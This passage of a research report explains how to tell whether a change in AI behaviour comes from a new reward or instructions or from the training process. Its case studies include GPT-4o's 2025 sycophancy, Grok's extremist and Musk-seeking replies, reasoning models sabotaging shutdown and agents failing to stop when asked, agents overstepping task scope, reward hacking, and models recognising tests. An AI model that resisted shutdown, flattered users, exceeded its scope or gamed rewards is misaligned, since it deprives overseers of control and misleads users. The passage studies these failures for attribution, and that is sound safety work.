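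Jueng changed only the reward for falling into a pit. The agent ended in a pit in all ten training runs with a reward of +5 and in all ten with a reward of +20. Anyone watching would conclude that the agent had the same problem both times.

To check, Jueng used value iteration, a calculation that finds the best possible behaviour for a given reward without relying on what the agent learned. Each later step counts for 0.95 times as much as the one before it. The goal is eight moves away, so the route to it is worth

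0.95⁷ × 10 − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) ≈ 6.38.

The nearest pit is four moves away. If it pays p points, the route to it is worth

0.95³ × p − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) ≈ 0.857p − 0.285.

The two are equal at p ≈ 7.77. Below that value the goal is the better destination, and above it the pit is.

| Reward for the pit | Value of the pit route | Gap against the goal route | What the agent learned |
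|---|---|---|---|
| −10 (the original) | −8.86 | −15.24 | To reach the goal |
| +5 | 4.00 | −2.38 | To enter a pit |
| +20 | 16.86 | +10.48 | To enter a pit |

At +20 the reward was misspecified, and the agent optimised it correctly. At +5 the written reward still clearly favoured the goal, but the agent kept falling into the closer pit, which ended the episode before it could discover the goal and learn its value. Jueng admits to first misreading this result as reward hacking, the exploitation of a faulty reward, despite having designed the environment and set its rewards.

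The +5 result also limits what the gap test can rule out. The original and edited rewards both favour the goal, but the edit still caused the new behaviour, because the agent reached the goal before the edit and stopped reaching it afterwards. The edit made the pit attractive enough to trap an agent that had explored too little. This is specification-side expansion, although the new specification does not favour the behaviour. When both gaps are negative, an investigator should still check whether the change altered what the agent encountered early in training.

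The length of the scoring period also matters. When the pit is worth +5, the pit route has earned 4.00 after four moves and the route to the goal has lost 0.37. An investigator who stopped scoring there would get the wrong sign for the difference between the two routes.

Nobody can run value iteration over all the answers a language model might give. The nearest substitute is to collect many outputs from both releases, score them all and see which kind scores highest. If the best-scoring outputs are narrow but the model mostly produces wide ones, a failure of learning becomes a more likely explanation. The search can still miss a better wide output that neither model produced.

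### Graders and environments that change without a new version

A reward model learns from a limited set of rated answers, and its scores are less reliable for answers unlike those. Suppose the March reward model learned that longer explanations go with better repairs, which was roughly true when explanations ran from two to ten lines. If the April assistant attaches three pages of explanation to every sweeping change, the same reward model may score those changes very highly. The record would correctly show that the reward model had not changed, but it would now be rewarding outputs that nobody had tested.

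Rescoring can still catch this if the investigator uses the preserved network and real outputs from the new assistant. Both the March reward and the later one will favour the wide outputs, which correctly indicates a pre-existing flaw. But the network's score is only a proxy reward, the quantity that training computes in place of what the designers want, so people should also rate a sample of the same pairs without knowing the network's scores. If they prefer the narrow outputs, the reward model is misjudging these pairs, but if they prefer the wide ones too, the fault may lie in what the developer asked raters to judge.

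Some developers retrain the reward model while the main model is still learning. "The April reward" is then a series of networks, and the investigator needs a dated copy of each. Scoring everything with the last network could hide a flaw that shaped the model's behaviour partway through training, before the developer corrected it.

Environments can break because they depend on software or services that someone else controls. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-support agent that looks up a user's past orders through an outside service. When the service limits the number of requests, the lookup fails and the agent gives generic advice. If this happened in a training environment, the agent could not earn reward for advice tailored to the user, and training would reinforce generic advice.

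The same sort of failure can widen behaviour. Suppose one of the coding assistant's practice exercises downloads the latest release of a software library, and a new release is incompatible with the rest of the project. The narrow repair now fails the test, and only an assistant that also upgrades the other libraries passes. Training therefore starts rewarding the wider behaviour, although the developer has not changed the exercise, the grader or the reward weights.

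Developers can detect such changes by keeping a few reference rollouts with known scores for each environment and replaying their actions at intervals. If a score moves, something in the environment or its grader has changed. Storing the software with the task prevents some of these changes, but a task that uses the live web is harder to freeze. For deployed agents, Ezell and colleagues recommend recording each tool's version, its errors and its state before, during and after the interaction.

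### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, it knew that the reward had changed, but it still could not say with confidence what had made the updated model flatter users. OpenAI reported that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

People outside OpenAI had little to compare. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) noted that the update had no official changelog. OpenAI's release note for 25 April described better timing for saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and subtle changes that made the model more proactive. The note left out the new reward signal based on users' ratings. OpenAI disclosed that signal a week later and acknowledged that its release notes had contained too little information.

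OpenAI tentatively blamed the combination of changes. It called this explanation an "early assessment", wrote that the changes "may have played a part", and judged that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen cases in which the model's memory of a user made the flattery worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Ezell and colleagues cite the episode as one whose cause was not obvious even to the developer.

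A calculation with invented numbers shows how changes that look harmless alone could produce flattery together. Suppose the primary signal has a weight of 1 and scores a flattering answer 0.4 lower than a balanced one. The developer considers adding two signals, each with a weight of 0.3, that both score the flattering answer 0.7 higher. Adding either one gives a gap of −0.4 + 0.21 = −0.19, so the balanced answer still scores higher overall. Adding both gives −0.4 + 0.42 = +0.02, so the flattering answer scores higher. The real update also changed data and memory, which are hard to represent in a weighted sum, but the example shows why testing each change separately could not have ruled out this result.

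The trial before launch had another weakness, because it relied partly on user ratings, the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at measures such as their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used the product. If the reward signal favoured agreeable answers, a model that had learned to give them would also do well in the trial, so the good results were weak evidence that the reward was sound.

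OpenAI's two accounts also leave unclear what the old reward contained. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the signals OpenAI generally used to teach its models, and attributes the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. The later account describes an "additional reward signal" based on those ratings. OpenAI may previously have used the ratings in another way, or the first account may have described a recent practice as a general one. This affects the attribution because, if the old reward already gave the ratings some weight, it may also have favoured flattery in some situations, and the update would then have enlarged an existing flaw.

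Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* instead describes the episode as reward hacking, in which the AI exploits the feedback mechanism to win superficial approval. This is compatible with OpenAI's account, because a developer can introduce a flawed signal that a model then exploits. But calling it reward hacking only identifies a problem with the reward, not when the problem began. Scoring the same flattering and balanced answers with the old and new rewards would help to date it, but neither of OpenAI's accounts reports such a comparison.

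The rollback was good evidence about the update as a whole. It took about 24 hours, and OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. If flattery fell when the old model returned, while users and their requests stayed much the same, then some difference between the two releases caused the drop.

OpenAI could not tell from the rollback which difference caused the behaviour, because the rollback restored the old reward, data, use of memory and trained weights all at once. In the two-by-two table, it returned ChatGPT to the cell for the old specification and old optimiser, without creating either of the missing hybrids. OpenAI's account gives good reason to suspect specification-side expansion, since it describes several changes to the specification and a plausible way for them to have widened the behaviour. To establish that the ratings were responsible, OpenAI would have had to retrain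 the model without them.

### Published rules as evidence of intent

Outsiders can compare versions of one part of OpenAI's specification, the Model Spec, which is the company's public description of how its models should behave. It first appeared in May 2024. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI announced that it would regularly publish new versions in a public repository.

The versions around the GPT-4o update are especially useful because the published rules became stricter before the model became more flattering. On 12 February 2025, OpenAI (2025) told its models not to flatter users or agree with them all the time, but allowed white lies that were necessary for good conversation. On 11 April, two weeks before the update, OpenAI (2025) kept the wording of the section on flattery but disallowed white lies.

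The Model Spec's stricter rules make it unlikely that OpenAI wanted the flattery, but they do not show that the specification as a whole discouraged it, because OpenAI had added a new reward signal in the meantime. An investigator who looked only at the Model Spec would have seen flattery increase despite the stricter rules, and might have blamed the optimiser for a change that probably began with the reward.

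Later versions include changes that bear on how widely a model acts:

| Version | Relevant change |
|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | Agents should act only within a scope that the user has agreed to, and should limit and disclose side effects |
| 27 October 2025 | Models may sometimes treat the output of a tool as having implicit authority, if this fits the user's intent |
| 18 August 2026 | New guidance covers false or unsupported premises and asks models to be clear about their capabilities and limits |

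If an agent became more likely to exceed its task after September 2025, the change would go against the published intent. The October clarification is more ambiguous, because a model that began to act on instructions in a web page or file might be following the clarification or stretching it beyond the user's intent. The text is a reason to test this possibility, but it cannot show whether OpenAI had trained the model on it.

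OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes the rules from the means of enforcing them, calling the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation". It also explains that the Spec usually describes behaviour the company wants up to about three months ahead, so the publication date is a poor guide to when a rule entered training. A model released one week after a new version may have finished training under the old one. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) cautioned that the public text may omit details and that its production models did not yet fully reflect it.

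The company gives four reasons why models' behaviour differs from the rules in the Model Spec. Training may lag behind the text, it may accidentally teach the wrong thing, it cannot cover every situation, and what a model learns may generalise in unintended ways. These reasons include faults in both the specification and the optimiser's response to it. A breach of the Model Spec is therefore evidence of unintended behaviour, but is not enough to show whether the specification or the optimiser caused it.

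Changes to the rules can also distort measurements of the models. A polite white lie, for example, could comply with the rules of February 2025 and break those of April, so two models that gave the same answer could be scored differently. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that its models followed the Model Spec much better than its best system of the previous May. It attributed most of the improvement to better training and some to changes in policy. When it compared several generations of models in 2026, it again found broad improvement, with a small part due to judging older models by newer rules. An investigator can separate these effects by judging the older and newer models under both versions of the rules.

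## Running the same trained model under old and new instructions

New instructions and tools act on a finished model, so an investigator can measure their effect without training anything. The investigator freezes the weights, gives the model the same tasks in the old and new harnesses, and compares how often the wider behaviour appears. This takes fewer resources than any other way of filling a missing cell in the two-by-two table.

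### Setting up the swap

Suppose the coding assistant's April release has new weights and a new harness, and does more than it was asked in 20% of attempts, compared with 2% for the March release. The investigator runs the April weights in the March harness. If the rate falls to about 2%, the rise depended on the new harness. If it stays near 20%, the cause is in the weights or in something both runs share, such as an outside service that has changed since March. OpenAI's creature words fit the second pattern, becoming more common both with and without the Nerdy instructions.

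The investigator should also run the March weights in the April harness, because the new harness may widen behaviour only when combined with the new weights. If a company changes only a live product's instructions, running the model under both versions measures the whole change in behaviour.

Everything except the instructions has to stay the same, which is hard to ensure. A hosted model's name may point to different weights from one month to the next. Each attempt must start with the same files and stored memories, because an agent that remembers its last attempt faces an easier task. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) caution in *ShutdownMod*, a study of whether agents stop when asked, that requesting identical settings does not establish that every provider applied them.

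Each task needs several attempts in each harness, but ten attempts at one task are less informative than one attempt at each of ten tasks, because attempts at the same task tend to go the same way. With n tasks, m attempts at each, and a correlation ρ between attempts at the same task, the effective number of independent attempts is

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Fifty tasks with ten attempts each, and a correlation of 0.3 between attempts at the same task, provide about as much information as 135 independent attempts (500/3.7). Biyani and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole tasks when they calculate their margins of error.

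Long tasks are expensive to repeat from the start. Biyani and colleagues instead cut a recording of an agent's work at a chosen point, insert a request to stop, and record how the model responds. An investigator could use the same method to compare two sets of instructions. This measures less than a full replay because new instructions cannot affect the steps before the cut.

### Changing one component at a time

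Swapping the whole harness does not show which part of it mattered. It may not even show whether the cause was the specification or the optimiser, since a harness contains instructions and tools but also limits on time and computing, which belong to the optimiser. The investigator therefore has to vary the parts separately.

The simplest plan is to change one part of the old harness per run, but this misses interactions between parts, as *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) points out. A factorial design finds them by running every combination of old and new parts. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) did this for an agent that translates mathematics into a formal language, using all eight combinations of three kinds of tool switched on or off.

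Four components (instructions, tools, memory and time limit), each either old or new, give 16 combinations, but eight may be enough. The investigator can run the old harness, the new harness, and the six mixtures in which exactly two components are new. These runs separate the effect of each component from every interaction between two components. But the interactions remain mixed in pairs, so the investigator cannot, for example, tell an interaction between instructions and tools from one between memory and the time limit.

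Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, used a much larger version to study acts that people would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message. They chose values at random for 12 features of a situation, in 11 environments, and collected 628,653 responses from 23 language models. They then fitted a logistic regression, in which

odds of the act = e^(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂).

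Here b is the baseline for a model and environment, and each c is the contribution of one feature. A feature that adds 0.69 to the exponent doubles the odds. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between its goal and people's, discouraging acts people would not approve of, and including instructions about acting independently. The formula has no interaction terms, so an investigator who suspects an interaction has to add a term for it.

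### Grok in May and July 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI twice blamed changed instructions when its chatbot, Grok, misbehaved on the social network X. In May 2025 Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations. In a statement that IT-Online quoted, xAI said an unauthorised modification to the bot's prompt on 14 May had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI reversed the change and promised to publish its prompts on GitHub.

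That is plausible, but outsiders could not test it. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* notes that xAI did not disclose how the prompt had been changed. Grok produced text presented as the offending instruction, but language models often invent such text. The public could read the repaired prompt but had no altered prompt to compare it with. The explanation also does not cover everything Grok posted that month. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI had not clarified whether the same modification caused Grok's posts doubting the Holocaust death toll.

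The evidence was better in July. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI changed Grok's public instructions. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported a new instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X*, reported another not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Musk at first said the bot had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI later said instead, as quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, that an update to code upstream of the bot late on 7 July had added deprecated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours.

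This time xAI published the instructions it held responsible. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that they encouraged Grok to speak bluntly without fear of offending, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI said Grok had put engaging the user ahead of its core values. A bot with these instructions could well answer an extremist post with more extremist content.

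xAI had made two changes within days of each other, the weekend edit and the accidental update, but it blamed only the second. Separating their effects would take four runs of the same weights, with and without each set of instructions, in every combination. Whatever xAI tested internally, it published the lines of the prompt but not the rate of extremist replies under each combination. It also stressed that the fault lay in the prompt, not the underlying model. If only the instructions changed, they caused the change in behaviour, but another model might have ignored them, and Czopek thought Grok's training had probably played a role too.

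The New York Times came closer to an outside comparison by testing Grok repeatedly as its prompts changed. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, by 11 July the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those on government and the economy, but Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. The tests measured political leaning, not extremist content, so they bear only indirectly on the incident. They suggest that instructions shift some of a model's answers much more easily than others.

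### The dispute over shutdown resistance

Researchers have tested instruction swaps more thoroughly on shutdown resistance, where a model interferes with an attempt to turn it off. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reports experiments at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents. Each model worked through simple maths problems and was told partway through that its machine was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. After the researchers added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still sometimes resisted, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time.

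Some readers objected that the instructions conflicted, because a model that shuts down cannot finish its problems. Schlatter and his colleagues then tried four clearer wordings. Resistance fell, but codex-mini, another OpenAI model, still prevented shutdown in 47% of runs when told to allow it "even if you have not completed the task".

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, took up the objection at Google DeepMind. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five conditions:

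| Condition | Runs with immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance notice that a shutdown message may come and that the model must comply | 84% |
| A clear statement that shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown request comes after the task | 100% |

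Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted any action except the one that triggered the shutdown as non-compliance, including an attempt to submit answers early, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage. The 93% figure for Gemini is therefore not a rate of sabotage. The clearest instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, which made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. With zero failures in n runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is roughly 0.3% for Gemini and 0.6% for the OpenAI models.

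The two researchers concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than a drive to survive. *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a small replication by BlueDot, supports this conclusion for o4-mini. The model resisted shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs with a Palisade prompt and in none of 100 runs with prompts modelled on DeepMind's.

Palisade's later results are less uniform. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises a study of thirteen models in which o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88–95% of baseline runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, but in only 2% when told that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". Thorstad considers the study weak evidence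 of a general danger, because most of the remaining resistance came from one model on one task. Palisade Research reported in February 2026 that explicit instructions also reduced but did not eliminate resistance in simulated trials with a robot.

The differences between models are the most informative evidence for attribution. The same added instruction lowered GPT-5's rate of resistance by at least 88 percentage points and Grok 4's by no more than 23. In the first experiments, Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted, even without an instruction to comply, while other models did resist under the same ambiguous instructions. The resistance therefore depended on the weights as well as the instructions. A higher reasoning setting at run time also more than doubled o4-mini's rate of sabotage, although it had no noticeable effect on most other models.

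A Palisade researcher replied that the two groups disagreed less than people thought, because both attributed much of the resistance to a drive to complete tasks and Palisade had never claimed to have found a general survival motive. The researcher added that DeepMind's wording had not eliminated resistance in every model Palisade tested. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, however, had found that Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than theirs in their own environment. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* acknowledges that current behavioural research mostly produces existence proofs, which show that a model can do something under certain conditions but reveal little about when or why it does.

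### Newer models with and without a way to check the request

Biyani and colleagues tested seven newer models in October 2026 and changed the harness while using the same models. In one version, an agent that received a request to stop could check a digital signature to confirm that its operator had sent it. In the other, the request arrived as plain text. The researchers also hid stop requests in files and query results that the agent read during its work, where the right response was to ignore them. These are the results on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks:

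| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check | Stopped for a hidden request, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

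Six of the seven models failed to stop in more runs without the check than with it. Fable 5 failed to stop in 23% of runs without the check and in none with it. It was also among the hardest to stop with a hidden request, so caution about unverified messages is a more likely explanation than the strong drive to keep working that an investigator might suspect from the 23% alone. The swap cannot show which part of the new harness mattered, because the researchers added a named operator, a signature, an action for checking it and a reminder all at once, and also interrupted each task at more points.

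Uncertainty about the sender does not explain every failure. In recordings of real developers' conversations, the models failed to stop in 1.4% of tests, and 60.8% of those failures came after the harness had confirmed the signature. Some models wrote that the task took priority or was nearly finished. These explanations suggest possible causes but do not establish them, and on one of the two benchmarks about half of the failures came with no explanation.

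### Suppressing a behaviour without finding its cause

An instruction can hold back a disposition that training produced, just as a painkiller can remove a headache that was not caused by a lack of painkillers. So if a clear instruction removes a behaviour, it does not follow that the lack of that instruction caused it.

Suppose the coding assistant's developer responds to the April widening by adding a rule against unrequested edits. With invented figures, the rates of overstepping might be:

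| | March instructions | April instructions | April instructions plus the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| March weights | 2% | 3% | 1% |
| April weights | 19% | 20% | 1% |

The April weights added 17 points, while the April instructions added only one with either set of weights. The developer may still blame the instructions, because the new rule almost eliminates the behaviour. But the rule was also absent in March, when the assistant rarely overstepped. To find what caused a change, the investigator has to restore the old version of whatever changed. Adding something that neither release contained shows only that the developer can control the behaviour.

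In a real case from July 2025, Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own. xAI edited the prompt to stop this, and Simon Willison, a programmer who examined the edit, highlighted a new line requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis". But according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, nothing in the earlier prompt had instructed Grok to consider those views. Willison attributed the searches to the model's ability to identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, and xAI gave a similar account. The edit could therefore suppress the searches, but it did not reverse an instruction that had caused them.

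The shutdown dispute depends partly on the same distinction. One commenter on Palisade's post suspected that the models were behaving as if they were still in training, where a program grades each finished task. The commenter rewrote the prompt so that allowing a shutdown earned the points. In 100 runs each, o3 and o4-mini never avoided shutdown, and codex-mini avoided it once. If the commenter is right, the new prompt worked by redirecting a habit that training had produced, without removing it. The result also fits DeepMind's account, since the rewritten prompt made the priorities clearer too.

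Another commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post argued that developers can patch each instance of such behaviour with an explicit instruction without showing that the model lacks the underlying reasoning. One author agreed that clearer instructions were "a sticking plaster, not a universal remedy". The author wrote that the experiment was meant to find which factors had a large effect in this environment, and that their effect was so large that the environment revealed little about self-preservation. An investigator can look for a suppressed disposition by testing situations that the new instruction does not mention.

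### Wording and the recognition of tests

Small changes in wording can have larger effects than the change under investigation. When Biyani and colleagues ran the command-line tasks without the signature check, the models failed to stop in 31.1% of cases after a warning that they had nearly used up their text budget, and in 3.1% after an emergency halt from a human overseer. Both messages contained an order to terminate immediately, but some models treated the budget warning as a deadline. Moving an instruction can also change the results. Resistance increased when Palisade's researchers moved their instruction to allow shutdown from the user's message to the system prompt, which OpenAI trains its models to give priority. An investigator should therefore test several paraphrases of both the old and the new instructions. If the rate varies as much between paraphrases as between versions, the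 comparison has not shown that changing the version had an effect.

Searching for a prompt that produces or removes a behaviour can also exaggerate the measured effect of changing the prompt. Järviniemi and colleagues describe an investigator who keeps adjusting a scenario that threatens the model until it misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees less misbehaviour. Some of the fall would have followed almost any edit, because the investigator had selected an unusually effective combination. To reduce this error, Järviniemi and colleagues adjusted their scenarios using randomly chosen settings and models. The same error can arise when someone tunes a prompt until a behaviour disappears. The commenter on Palisade's post had tuned the new prompt on o4-mini and codex-mini, so the result for o3 is the fairest test of it.

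New instructions can also change whether a model takes the situation for a test. Rajamanoharan and Nanda examined Gemini's written reasoning in the runs where it failed to comply. Gemini raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 33% of those runs under the original instructions and in 89% with advance notice. Advance notice cut non-compliance without this suspicion from about 62% of all runs to 2%, but cut non-compliance with it only from about 31% to 14%. The researchers did not report how often Gemini had the same suspicion when it complied, so these figures do not establish that the suspicion caused the failures.

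Recordings of real work make a test harder to recognise. Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The average was at least 0.95 for the two benchmarks. For the developers' conversations it was 0.79, even after the request to stop, which is close to the 0.81 the same judges gave transcripts from actual use. The judges' estimates may differ from what the tested models recognise. Järviniemi and colleagues measured recognition more directly by counting how often Claude 4.5 models mentioned being tested, and found that some of the features they varied also changed this rate. An investigator comparing two harnesses should make the same count in both, in case a new instruction reveals the test.

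## Retraining with the specification held fixed or deliberately changed

Swapping instructions needs no training, but measuring the effect of a new reward, environment or set of examples requires retraining. In a fixed-specification comparison, the investigator keeps the reward, environments, data and instructions the same and varies the number of training steps, model size or amount of search. This fills cell B(S₀,O₁) of the two-by-two table. In a changed-specification comparison, the investigator keeps the training procedure the same and changes one part of the specification. This fills B(S₁,O₀) if nothing else in the specification changed between the releases.

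### Setting up the runs

Suppose again that in April the developer of the coding assistant began to reward finished projects and doubled the length of training. To hold the specification fixed, the investigator takes the weights from which the March training started and trains them for twice as long under the March specification. To change only the specification, the investigator trains the same starting weights for the original length with the April reward. Repeating the March training exactly is also useful, because the same training could have produced a different model from the March release.

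The starting weights matter because reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that the model already produces. A flawed reward has many more chances to reinforce overstepping in a model that oversteps in 5% of attempts than in one that oversteps in 0.1%. If the developer trained the April model from the finished March model, the new runs should also start from the March model. Models of different sizes can't share starting weights, and because each is pre-trained separately, a difference between them may come from pre-training. Using several sizes from one model family reduces this problem.

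The runs should also use equal computing, which could mean the same number of training steps or the same amount of text. If the April exercises last an hour and the March exercises five minutes, matching the steps gives the April run far more text to learn from, while matching the text gives it fewer complete attempts. The investigator should report which one was matched and check whether matching the other changes the result. New exercises also displace old ones when the total stays the same, so a rise in overstepping might come from losing the old exercises. A further run that replaces the same old exercises with neutral ones would test this.

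Freezing a reward means freezing the trained network that computes it. If the developer retrains that network while the main model is learning, a longer run is trained against a different reward function from a shorter one, so comparing the two runs no longer holds the specification fixed.

### Seeds, breadth and a threshold

Two runs with identical settings still end differently, because chance affects the order of the examples and the answers that the model happens to try. Researchers control these choices with a number called a seed, and repeat the training with several seeds to see how much the result varies. Suppose the rate of overstepping has a standard deviation of s between seeds and an average of r. If the investigator trains k models and tests each one n times, the standard error of the average rate is

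√[s²/k + r(1 − r)/(kn)].

With s = 5 percentage points, r = 20%, three seeds and 1,000 tests per model, the standard error is 3.0 points. Ten times as many tests would reduce it only to 2.9. With three runs per specification, the 95% interval for the difference between two specifications would be about ±12 points. Six runs per specification would narrow it to about ±7. Extra tests cost less than extra training runs, but they can't make up for having too few runs.

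To measure breadth, the investigator needs situations that training never used and that are increasingly different from the training tasks. For the coding assistant, these might be repairs in another programming language, then edits to a document, then changes to a calendar. If overstepping rises only in the kinds of repair the assistant practised, training has strengthened a local habit, but if it also rises in the calendar tasks, the behaviour has widened.

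Before training, the investigator should write down what will count as a widening. One possible rule is an average rise of at least five points over the repeated March runs, in at least three of eight held-out categories, at the last training step. Without such a rule, the investigator can easily pick the category and training step with the largest difference, and some category will nearly always show a difference.

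### Longer training and wider search

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made one of the first systematic comparisons with the specification held fixed. They built nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulations: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them on a true reward that training never used. They mainly varied model size, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand, but also varied the number of training steps, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations.

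As the models grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, abruptly for four of them. In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy measured average speed. Small models merged and slightly slowed the traffic behind them. Above a certain size, the models stopped their cars on the slip road. The many cars already on the motorway kept their speed, so the average rose, but the stopped cars made no progress. The proxy had rewarded this from the start, so the cause was a flaw in the reward that only the larger models exploited.

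Longer training had a similar effect in Riverraid, where the proxy put too little weight on smooth flying. The true reward rose with the proxy reward at first, then fell. But more pressure was not always harmful. When the proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger models mostly flew better, and their game score improved along with the proxy reward.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found a smoother pattern in language models. Because human ratings are expensive, they instead treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward, and used its preferences to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised against a proxy using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest.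 Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the language model's weights.

To measure how far each method moved the model, Gao and colleagues used d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised model and the starting model. The true reward, set to zero at the start, followed a different curve for each method. In both, a governs the early gain and b the later loss. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak, and setting the reward to zero gives the point at which the whole gain has gone:

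| Method | True reward | Peak | Whole gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d(a − b d) | d = a/(2b) | d = a/b |
| Reinforcement learning | d(a − b log d) | d = e^(a/b − 1) | d = e^(a/b) |

If the curves continue that far, best-of-n loses all its gain at twice the distance of its peak, and reinforcement learning loses all its gain at about 2.7 times the distance of its own peak. The proxy score keeps rising well past the peak, so a developer watching only the proxy will see no warning. The reinforcement-learning formula fails very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinite slope.

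Best-of-n also moves the model slowly. Its divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, and d is the square root of that, so 1,000 answers give a d of about 2.4 and 60,000 answers only about 3.2. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula from data up to 1,000 answers and then tested it at 60,000, which makes the fit more convincing than if they had chosen the formula after seeing all the results. Reinforcement learning diverged far more for the same improvement, so equal values of d do not mean equal optimisation pressure across methods.

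The same paper also compares different specifications, because the researchers varied the proxy. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the true reward declined less. More training comparisons also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 performed little better than chance. A developer who sees quality fall after a long run can therefore shorten the run or improve the reward model.

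*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends these curves to training methods that learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. It reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward. The decline can therefore occur without a separate reward model to exploit.

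Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the theory. In their simplified model, the gain in true reward can be no larger than

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread of true reward among possible answers, and p the fraction of answers relevant to a given prompt. Square-root-logarithmic growth in M fitted their experiments well, with reward models of up to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. Doubling the data adds at most 0.69 to the logarithm, so it justifies only a little more optimisation.

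The minimum in this formula makes the specification, which includes M, interact with the optimiser, which uses K. If σ is 1 and both K and the logarithm start at 4, raising only one of them to 9 leaves the limit at √8, or about 2.8, while raising both increases it to √18, or about 4.2.

These studies measure how good the behaviour is, not how widely it occurs. True reward can fall because answers become longer and worse, even if the model takes no new kind of action, so anyone investigating a widening still has to add the held-out tests.

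### Larger models

The evidence on model size is less consistent. Pan and colleagues found that larger models often did more harm under a flawed reward. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the divergence at which the true reward peaked and the gap between proxy and true reward were almost the same in both. Two sizes are too few to establish a rule. The results may also differ because Pan and colleagues trained small control networks for a single task, while both of Gao's models could already write competent answers when training began.

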